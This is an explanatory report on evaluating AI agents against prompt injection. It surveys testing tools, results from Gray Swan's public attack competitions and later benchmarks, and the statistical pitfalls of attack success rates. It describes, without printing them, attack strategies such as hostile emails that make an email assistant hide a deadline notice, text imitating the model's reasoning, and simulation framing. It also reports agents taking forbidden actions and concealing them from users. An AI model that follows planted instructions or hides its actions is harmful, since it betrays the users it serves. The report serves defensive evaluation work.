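Inspect, from UK AISI, is a general framework for evaluating models and agents. A test has a set of cases, an agent or other procedure that attempts them, and a scorer. Inspect runs the cases and saves a log. Testers have to decide what to test, but they can take ready-made evaluations from a companion collection that includes AgentDojo.

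To test the deadline attack in Inspect, someone would have to build a mailbox, connect the assistant's tools and write the hostile email. The scorer would catch the change to the deadline notice if it checked the mailbox itself, but would miss it, as PyRIT's would, if it read only the summary. Inspect can therefore avoid the gap that the Cloud Security Alliance identified, but only if the person who writes the test has the scorer check the mailbox.

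Inspect can run tools in a sandbox and apply approval rules to an agent's tool calls, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*. These rules help contain an experiment, but a blocked call shows only that Inspect's rule works, since the product's harness may have no such rule. Inspect can also give a person the same task in the same sandbox, which helps a tester check whether an agent failed because the task was impossible.

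The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena kit packages scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' public competition as software. An attack succeeded in the competition if it caused a specific tool call, which is easier to judge than whether an agent followed a vague instruction to misbehave. Like the competition, the scenarios are limited to a single turn.

### Scanners for MCP servers

A company can also check a tool before connecting it to an agent. A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard) scans MCP servers, skills and the software that runs AI systems, and can also red-team agents. Agent Security Index repeats the project's warning that A.I.G's web interface has no login, so a company should not make it reachable from the internet, where a stranger might be able to use the scanner or read its findings.

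Before approving a connection to the currency converter, the company could scan the converter's server for hostile descriptions and known software flaws, then review the report. A clean report would have limited value, because a scanner that reads only descriptions will miss hostile text in a tool's results, and the supplier could change the tool after the scan.

Scanners that only read code or descriptions can also miss faults that fuzzers such as ToFu find by running the tool. But neither method shows whether the email assistant's model would follow instructions in a hostile tool description, or whether its harness would stop the resulting call.

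### Which tool answers which question?

Excessive permissions are the hardest of these problems to find with the tools. Promptfoo has plugins that try to make an agent reach data or functions beyond its role, but an agent can pass because its model refused the request, even though its access token might still allow it to delete the whole mailbox. Clarity, which Microsoft released alongside RAMPART, takes a team through questions about a product's design and possible failures. Those questions might lead someone to ask why a summarising tool needs to change messages, but Clarity doesn't inspect the token either.

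The direct test is to send the mail service a request to delete a message, using the assistant's token for a test account, and see whether the request succeeds.

The table shows what each tool can establish about an agent:

| Tool | Unsafe text | Wrong tool call | Changed state | Excessive permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Yes | Only if the reply reveals it | No | No |
| PyRIT | Yes | Only if the reply reveals it, or with a custom scorer | Only with a custom scorer | No |
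| RAMPART | Yes | Yes, if the adapter reports tool calls | Yes, if the adapter reports side effects | Only if an attack exposes it |
| Promptfoo | Yes | Yes, with tracing | Only with an added check | Partly, by tempting the agent to exceed its role |
| AgentDojo | Not its main purpose | Yes, through the call's effects | Yes, in simulated accounts | No |
| Inspect | Depends on the scorer | Depends on the scorer | Depends on the scorer | Only if the tester builds the real permissions into the test |
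| MCP server scanners | No | No, but they can flag a description that might cause one | No | Can find flaws in a server, but not an overly broad token |

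## What have the largest tests of agents found?

Open-source tools can show a company how its own agent fails, but not how the underlying model compares with others or how it would hold up against hundreds of skilled attackers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has gathered evidence on both by paying the public to attack agents. It has published results from two large competitions, one held in spring 2025 and a later one reported in March 2026.

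### The 2025 competition

The first competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from UK AISI and several AI developers. Zou, Lin and colleagues report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. One participant got a medical assistant to look up another patient's records and reveal them.

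About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.4 per cent. The attackers eventually caused every violation they were aiming for on every model.

Participants could attack directly as the user or plant text in material that the agent would read. Planted text succeeded in an average of 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. Developers may have put more work into training models to refuse user requests than to resist instructions in tool output.

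Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the agents broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, and with ten attacks the figure approached 100 per cent for most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did no better than the rest, although neither was in the competition, so the attacks had been written for other models.

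Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on less robust ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Some attacks could be reused with almost no rewriting. One template, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58 per cent of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B.

The competition did not require attackers to hide anything, so an agent that made a forbidden purchase and then told the user about it still counted as broken.

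### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Dziemian and colleagues made concealment part of the task in the later competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The deadline attack also comes from this competition. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2 per cent) succeeded.

Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with specialised tools, such as email or home automation, and 15 involved coding agents. The other eight involved computer-use agents, which look at a screen and operate a mouse and keyboard.

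An attack normally had to pass two checks to succeed. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final reply gave the user any sign of it. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5 per cent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0 per cent) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3 per cent). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5 per cent. Rates also differed by setting:

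| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 3.13% |
| Coding | 2.51% |

Most models were most vulnerable to attack in tool use, but the best and worst models were more vulnerable in computer use. Attacks on Opus 4.5, the best, succeeded 1.1 per cent of the time in computer use and 0.6 per cent in tool use. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst, the figures were 16.2 and 8.9 per cent.

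The low rate for coding may not mean coding agents are safer. Gray Swan built those scenarios from records of real coding sessions, while a language model simulated some of the tools in the other scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the coding scenarios looked more like the models' safety training, which would have made the attacks easier to resist.

#### What the headline rates hide

The reported rates understate how often the models took harmful actions, because an attack counted as a success only if the model's reply also concealed the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about 53 per cent of those cases. Opus 4.5's replies passed in only 23.7 per cent of such cases, so its overall rate of 0.5 per cent implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts.

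Whether the 0.5 or the 2 per cent figure matters more depends on the action. If the email assistant hides a deadline notice but mentions this in its summary, the user can still open the notice. If it sends a private document to a stranger, telling the user afterwards does not undo the disclosure.

A model that resists most attempts can also fail in many different scenarios. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks when the competition ended.

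#### The kinds of attack that worked

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 broad strategies. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded most often (4.3 per cent), followed by requests to skip safety checks (4.1 per cent) and promises or threats (4.0 per cent). These rates are only slightly above the overall average of 3.2 per cent, so no single strategy explains the results. Imitating the model's reasoning also had an advantage because most of the models ran with their own reasoning switched off.

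The most effective attack strategies differed between settings, so a company that tests only its coding agent would learn little about which attacks to expect against its email assistant.

### Why did some attacks work on many models?

To test whether attacks that worked on one model would work on others, Gray Swan took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. It reran them on the original 13 models, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that can't read images. 53 per cent of the attacks worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, compared with 2.5 per cent on Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 figure includes attacks that participants had first found on that model.

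How far an attack spread depended heavily on which model it had first beaten:

| Model the attack first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not a transfer | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

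Dziemian and colleagues think the attacks that work on robust models exploit something basic in how all these models follow instructions. Developers have trained the robust models to ignore simple tricks, so an attack that still works must exploit a different weakness. Most models probably share that weakness because they all learn to obey text that appears authoritative. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion supports this view.

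Selection could produce much of this pattern even if the models share no flaw. An attack that beats a difficult target is likely to be strong, and strong attacks tend to beat easy targets too. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. The evidence about Opus 4.5 comes from only 44 attacks.

Some attacks work across tasks as well as models. The largest family of near-identical attacks contained 63 examples, all written by one participant, which presented the situation to the agent as a simulation. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so one person can expose a weakness in products from several companies.

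Gray Swan has published 95 of the attacks, all of which worked on Qwen3 VL 235B but on none of the closed models. If the company behind the email assistant uses a leading closed model and tests it with these attacks, it should expect few or no failures. That result would be almost no evidence that the model can resist the attacks that have worked on stronger models. Gray Swan shares those attacks only with the developers concerned and with government institutes.

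An attack that succeeds once can fail when repeated. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many failed.

### Why was capability a poor guide?

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether more capable models are better at noticing tricks by comparing attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Attacks on the more capable models succeeded slightly less often. The correlation was -0.31, which suggests that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models. With so few models, the link could also be chance (p = 0.3).

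Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on the science questions, but their attack success rates were 8.5 and 4.8 per cent. Zou and colleagues had found similar mismatches in 2025. o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable abilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but it was not proportionally more robust.

These results make sense because answering science questions requires knowledge and reasoning, whereas resisting an injection requires recognising whose instructions count. A model that is very good at carrying out complicated instructions can also carry out those from an attacker. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the model's family and how its developer trained it than on its capability.

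Within a model family, the more capable model often did better, as with the three Claude models. But a company can't rely on this when choosing a model, because in some later Claude results the more capable model did worse.

Extra reasoning before answering had mixed effects on robustness to attacks. In the Arena reruns, 30 per cent of attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35 per cent without it. In 2025, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but had almost no effect on o3-mini.

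### Are the Arena's rates too high or too low?

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because participants knew more than a real attacker usually would. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off their extra filters, so the tests measured models without some of the protection that products normally have.

However, a skilled attacker with a particular target could exceed these figures, which average the attempts of everyone who took part, including beginners. The single-turn limit also ruled out follow-up emails, and the concealment requirement excluded attacks that caused harm openly.

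Effort was also uneven, because participants chose which scenarios to attack and could switch between the anonymised models at any time. A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. The order of the models is more trustworthy than the exact attack success rates. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers a model faced and the success rate of attacks on it.

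### How do newer models compare?

Newer models have since replaced those in the Arena. Gray Swan now runs competitions regularly and turns the best attacks into a benchmark, which it built with UK AISI, its US counterpart and several developers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports results from a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose these attacks because they had worked on many models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts:

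| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among models from other developers, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts. Most of the others fell between 24 and 53 per cent.

For Fable 5.1, the weakest setting is now computer use, where attackers succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time after 15 attempts. They succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time in coding and 0.0 per cent in tool use, which had been the weakest setting for most models in the Arena. This is encouraging for the email assistant, which works through tools. But an attack with a 0.1 per cent chance of success in each inbox would still succeed ten times on average across 10,000 inboxes.

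There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison between developers. First, Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published these results and sells some of the models tested. Second, Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their models so that they can make later models more robust. Newer models may have been trained on attacks that closely resemble those in the benchmark.

Some differences in the set-up put Anthropic's Claude models at a disadvantage. The models ran without their special protection against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other developers' models through those developers' public services, which may include such protection.

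#### The same models under an adaptive attacker

In the same document, Anthropic reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, in 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained the latest version of Shade on those scenarios and allowed it 200 attempts at each. The table shows how many attempts succeeded when the models used reasoning. The "probes" are an extra safeguard that checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

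| Model | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% |

A model that almost never fails against known attacks can fail most of the time against an attacker who has practised on the exact task. Anthropic points out that such an attacker is unrealistic, because real attackers can't get that practice.

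Fable 5.1's high rate comes from an interaction between safeguards. When Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity misuse blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. About 64 per cent of requests in this test went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and no attack succeeded on any of them.

That does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the requests the filter diverted. Those may have had the most dangerous content, leaving Fable 5.1 with easier cases. Still, a filter meant to stop one kind of misuse sent most of the work to an older model that attackers could hijack.

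Sonnet 5 resisted this attacker much better than Opus 5, although it is from a less capable line of models. It also had the lowest attack success rate in Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, at 0.28 per cent, compared with 2.09 per cent for Opus 5 and 2.64 per cent for Fable 5.1. Anthropic developed the browser attacks against an older Opus model, so they may work better against Opus than against Sonnet.

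No browser attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios when automatic permission review and probes were on. In 14 computer-use scenarios, two of Shade's 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, with or without probes.

### Which figures can't be compared?

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 alone range from below 1 per cent to above 90 per cent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures from the separate benchmark for Opus 4.5, and its *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives the July figure for Opus 5.

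| Model and test | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Arena competition | All participants' attempts, usually with concealment required | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Arena reruns | Attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.5, separate Gray Swan benchmark | One attempt with a very strong attack | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5, separate Gray Swan benchmark | At least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |
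| Opus 5, Arena-based benchmark, July 2026 | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, Arena-based benchmark, September 2026 | At least one success in 15 attempts | 4.8% |
| Opus 5, latest version of Shade | Attempts in coding scenarios, with reasoning and without probes | 90.93% |

Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0 per cent in July to 4.8 per cent in September because Anthropic changed what it measured, not because the model became less secure. The September results include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and they also count requests that a filter passed to an older model. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8 to 6.5 per cent for similar reasons. Comparing Opus 5's July result with Fable 5.1's September result would show an improvement from 2.0 to 1.0 per cent, but the improvement within the September results was from 4.8 to 1.0 per cent.

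The benchmark can also be unfair to models that took part in a competition, because participants wrote some of the attacks to beat them. Anthropic now leaves those models out of its comparison. The same problem affects the Arena's reruns, in which 16 per cent of attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is probably more robust, but the comparison also favours it because nobody had designed any of the attacks to beat it.

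The two competitions measured the success of indirect attacks differently, so their rates of 27.1 per cent in 2025 and 3.2 per cent in the Arena do not show a decline. The first figure is an average by session and the second is a share of attempts. The Arena also used different models and scenarios, and only it required concealment.

Results are also hard to compare across developers. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama models and found differences that make quick comparisons unreliable. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they scored too well for the tests to be informative. This is a reason to use harder tests, but it gives buyers no rate to compare with Anthropic's.

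Progress has not been steady even at one company. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says outside researchers complained that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection. They also complained that Anthropic had disclosed this quietly, under a reassuring headline.

Later models appear to resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But it also refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison, so a company can't assume that a model that resists prompt injection will also refuse its users' malicious requests. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress in the cheaper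 Claude Haiku 5.5.

The September benchmark results do not cover OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company choosing among these models for its email assistant would need rates for all three from the same version of the benchmark, with the same number of attempts and a clear statement of which safeguards were on.

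## How much does an attack success rate prove?

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Testers have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as a success or an attempt, so two honest teams can report very different rates for the same agent.

### What goes in the denominator

Participants in Gray Swan's Arena competition could try an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues count every attempt, which gives 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2 per cent. Counting only the 67,634 submissions would have raised the rate to 12.8 per cent.

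The choice matters just as much for individual models:

| What the rate counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among all attempts on that model | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Successes among rerun attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |

Opus 4.5 does better than Gemini on all three measures. Gemini's rate is 17 or 18 times as high on the first two, but less than three times as high on the third. The first measure includes many poor attempts by beginners, while the second leaves out attacks that never worked on anything.

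*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's document on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses to four of the prompts, or 1.2 per cent. But a user receives a single response, and Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response could be from about 0.2 to 1.2 per cent.

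### Many attempts at a small chance

Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.5 per cent, Opus 4.5's overall rate in the Arena, the formula gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
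| 1,000 | 99% |

A patient attacker can therefore overcome a low rate. But the formula can mislead, because real attempts don't all have the same chance of success. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. At 0.5 per cent per attempt, they should have succeeded at least once in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Uneven effort probably explains part of the gap, but some scenarios must also have been much harder than others.

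Two versions of the email assistant could both fail 0.5 per cent of the time but spread that risk differently. In the first, every task carries a 0.5 per cent risk per attempt. In the second, one task in ten carries a 5 per cent risk and the rest carry none. After 100 attempts on each task, an attacker would expect to succeed on 39 per cent of the first assistant's tasks but only 10 per cent of the second's. However, an attacker who knew which of the second assistant's tasks were vulnerable would almost certainly succeed on one of them within 100 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts.

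Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar effect in two Llama 2 chat models by varying the settings that control how random the models' answers are. With one answer per request, the attack success rate stayed near 20 per cent at all but the most random settings. With 49 answers per request, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose with randomness. Greater randomness gave more requests a small chance of success instead of almost none, and many of those requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

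### The 2025 agent-hijacking test

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early test of repeated attacks on an agent. The institute's staff used AgentDojo's simulated accounts to attack an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose five goals for the attacker. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most serious was to steal files, delete them and demand a ransom.

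The average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt per attack and 80 per cent with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. The remaining failures suggest that some attacks had little or no chance of success, however often the team repeated them.

The average also combined goals of very different seriousness. The attack that ran a malicious program succeeded often, while large-scale data theft succeeded much less often. CAISI warned that the lower rate was no reason to ignore data theft, because one success could do far more damage than many harmless emails. The model is long out of date, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

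### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss real successes or count failures as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

observed rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

In their example, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each, but the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. For the first system, the judge correctly identifies 76 per cent of the successes and wrongly counts 16 per cent of the failures as successes. For the second, those figures are 90 and 30 per cent. Checking only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

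False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent and the judge catches every success but counts 1 per cent of failures as successes, the observed rate is about 1.5 per cent, and about two-thirds of the reported successes are mistakes.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models. Checking an agent's actions with a program avoids some of these problems, but the Arena also needed a language model to judge concealment. The model scored each reply from 0 to 10 and required more than 7 on every criterion. The success rates depend on that threshold, which Dziemian and colleagues chose from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune on the Arena's data.

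### Random variation

Even with a perfect judge, a small test can mislead by chance. If none of 520 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.57 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly this upper limit.

Comparing two systems takes more data than measuring one. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Many well-known tests use only a few hundred prompts.

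These calculations assume independent attempts, but red teams often reuse one idea with small changes. If 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Zorz similarly notes that an automated attacker's thousands of successes may mostly repeat one technique.

The same caution applies to very large tests. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82 per cent for tool use, with a confidence interval of 4.68 to 4.96 per cent. The interval is narrow mostly because there were so many attempts. Another competition with different participants and scenarios could easily produce a rate outside it.

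### Old attacks

A rate measured with fixed attacks shows only robustness to a "frozen distribution", in the words of *AutoPI* (2026), which introduces an adaptive attacker.

CAISI's test shows how misleading such a rate can be. The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo succeeded 11 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US and UK institutes then developed new attacks for this model on a sample of office tasks, and the best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time on other office tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack settings, which the team had not used to develop them.

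The 11 per cent figure correctly measured how often an old attack succeeded, but a company would have been badly wrong to read it as the agent's chance of being hijacked.

### Refusals that look like safety

An agent that refuses the user's whole task also has a low attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak studies count refusal as safe behavior, though researchers increasingly question this.

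Some runs also end before the assistant reads the attack. If the assistant hides the deadline notice in 5 of 100 runs, the attack's success rate is 5 per cent. But if 60 of the 100 runs ended before the assistant read the hostile email, the attack succeeded in 5 of the remaining 40, or 12.5 per cent. Both figures are useful, since stopping early does protect the user, but only the second measures how well the assistant resists text that it has read.

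Testers should record whether the agent read the hostile text, whether it did what the attacker wanted, and whether it finished the user's task.

### Changing one thing at a time

When two tests use different models, harnesses, attacks and judges, nobody can tell which difference changed the attack success rate. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive, isolated-variable method, in which the tester changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. The method comes from a 14-model study published in October.

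To compare two models for the email assistant, the team would keep the same harness, permissions, inbox, user request, number of attempts and judge. To measure the effect of a filter, it would keep the model fixed and switch the filter on and off.

Adaptive attacks make it harder to compare two models, because the attacker writes different text for each. Sending both models the same emails would control the wording, but might favour whichever model the attacker had not practised on. Evaluators can instead give the attacker the same starting information and budget for each model and let the emails differ. This compares how well the models resist equal effort, though the attacker may still be better at attacking one of them.

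Changing one thing at a time can also miss how changes interact. Lee and colleagues' scientific agents were less safe than the bare model in some harnesses and safer in others. A team that compared two models in one harness could not assume that the same model would be safer in another.

### When can two rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate things worth comparing. Their medical analogy is a trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which would be unfair no matter how many patients took part.

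One study reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own jailbreak method and 31 per cent for a rival, but the comparison was unequal. The study generated 392 answers to each request with its own method and judged the most promising one, while it judged a single answer from the rival. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of 392 will be.

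Chouldechova and colleagues tested how well repetition alone works by sending a Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests from another study, 50 times each. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88 per cent on the same model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a new attack should clearly beat simple repetition before anyone calls it effective.

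The second condition is measurement validity, which means the test must measure what it claims to. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were ordinary questions, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A test of the email assistant would have the same fault if it counted the assistant as hijacked for archiving a newsletter the user wanted to clear.

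A test can also favor some models even when it uses the same attacker on all of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, inserted hostile text into 85 recorded agent sessions. The report warns against comparing models too confidently, because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models and a model may behave unexpectedly when continuing another model's session. A model from another developer could therefore have a low attack success rate partly because Shade wasn't trained against it.

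These conditions apply when someone wants to rank systems or attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red teaming has a different purpose, such as finding an unknown weakness, and doesn't need to produce a rate.

### The charge of "security theater"

Security theatre means visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University raised this charge against red teaming in their 2024 paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They examined the research literature, comments to the US government and six exercises, including Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and the public contest at DEF CON.

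The six exercises differed in their aims, methods and resources, and no standard governed what the organisers should disclose. Only three led to public examples of the harmful behaviour testers found. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce and left harder ones unexplored. A company could truthfully announce thousands of attacks even if nobody had tried the most important one.

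Feffer and colleagues think red teaming may be valuable and that companies may use it effectively behind closed doors, but they write that presenting it as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater". Majumdar and colleagues likewise consider red teaming only a small part of the tools needed for AI safety and security.

Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team acknowledge a "healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and respond with cases from the company's own products. Those cases support the usual reply to skeptics, which is that a failure found by a red team is firm evidence of a fault, even if finding none is weak evidence of safety because the testers may have missed one. If a tester shows that a hostile email can make an AI assistant hide a deadline notice, and can repeat the result, the company has a fault to fix whatever the attack's success rate.

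### How weak is a clean result?

Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure can show that a system is capable of failing, which no number of clean results can rule out. But a clean result can provide a good deal of evidence about how often the system fails.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its agent's failure rate is at some worrying level or only half that. The table, whose figures follow from Kaur's calculations, shows how strongly the result of 520 independent attempts would favour one rate over the other. Odds of 14 to 1 mean that the result is 14 times as likely under the favoured rate as under the other.

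| Possible failure rates | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 7 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

A clean result is strong evidence when failures are fairly common, but gives the company almost no information when they are rare. In the first row, even a single failure suggests that the rate is below 1 per cent, because an agent that failed 1 per cent of the time should have failed about five times. For a test of this size, Kaur puts the rate at which a clean result becomes more informative than one failure at about 0.13 per cent.

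Counting attempts this way doesn't work for an adaptive attacker. If an expert sends 100 emails, revising each in light of the last, Kaur counts that as one trial. A second trial would have to carry nothing over from the first and use a different tester or, for an automated attacker, a different random seed.

The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign also depends on how well the red team can tell safe agents from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, the team breaks an unsafe agent 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the agent is safe as if it is unsafe. If the team breaks the safe agent 85 per cent of the time, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely. The success rate against unsafe agents is the same in both cases, so that rate alone cannot show how strong the evidence is.

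Kaur recommends testing a red team on a positive control, a system with a known weakness. The email team could first attack a copy of the assistant with its safeguards removed. If the team could not hijack that copy, its failure to hijack the real product would be weak evidence that the product is safe.

### What a report must disclose

Kaur examined nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm measure reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Kaur's reporting template includes both numbers, along with the unit of trial and the uncertainty. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions adds the threat model, the testers' resources and access, and the reasons for withholding any details. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for the judge's error rates on each system, and *AutoPI* calls for reporting the number of attempts allowed for each attack success rate.

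For the email assistant, a useful report might contain entries like these, with invented figures:

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | The version on sale, with its usual model, filter and permissions |
| Attacker | A stranger who can send email but cannot see the mailbox or the assistant's replies |
| Origin of the attacks | 40 different emails, which two testers developed against this version in five days |
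| Successes and attempts | 12 successes in 2,000 attempts, with 50 attempts per email |
| Repeated attempts | 3 of the 40 emails succeeded at least once |
| Definition of success | The deadline notice is marked as read or missing from the summary |
| Judge | A program checks the mailbox and a model reads the summary; people rechecked 200 verdicts and found one error |
| Exposure to the attack | The assistant read the hostile email in 1,900 of the 2,000 attempts |
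| Ordinary work | The assistant completed 94 per cent of tasks without an attack and 91 per cent under attack |
| Positive control | 22 of the 40 emails succeeded at least once against a copy without safeguards |

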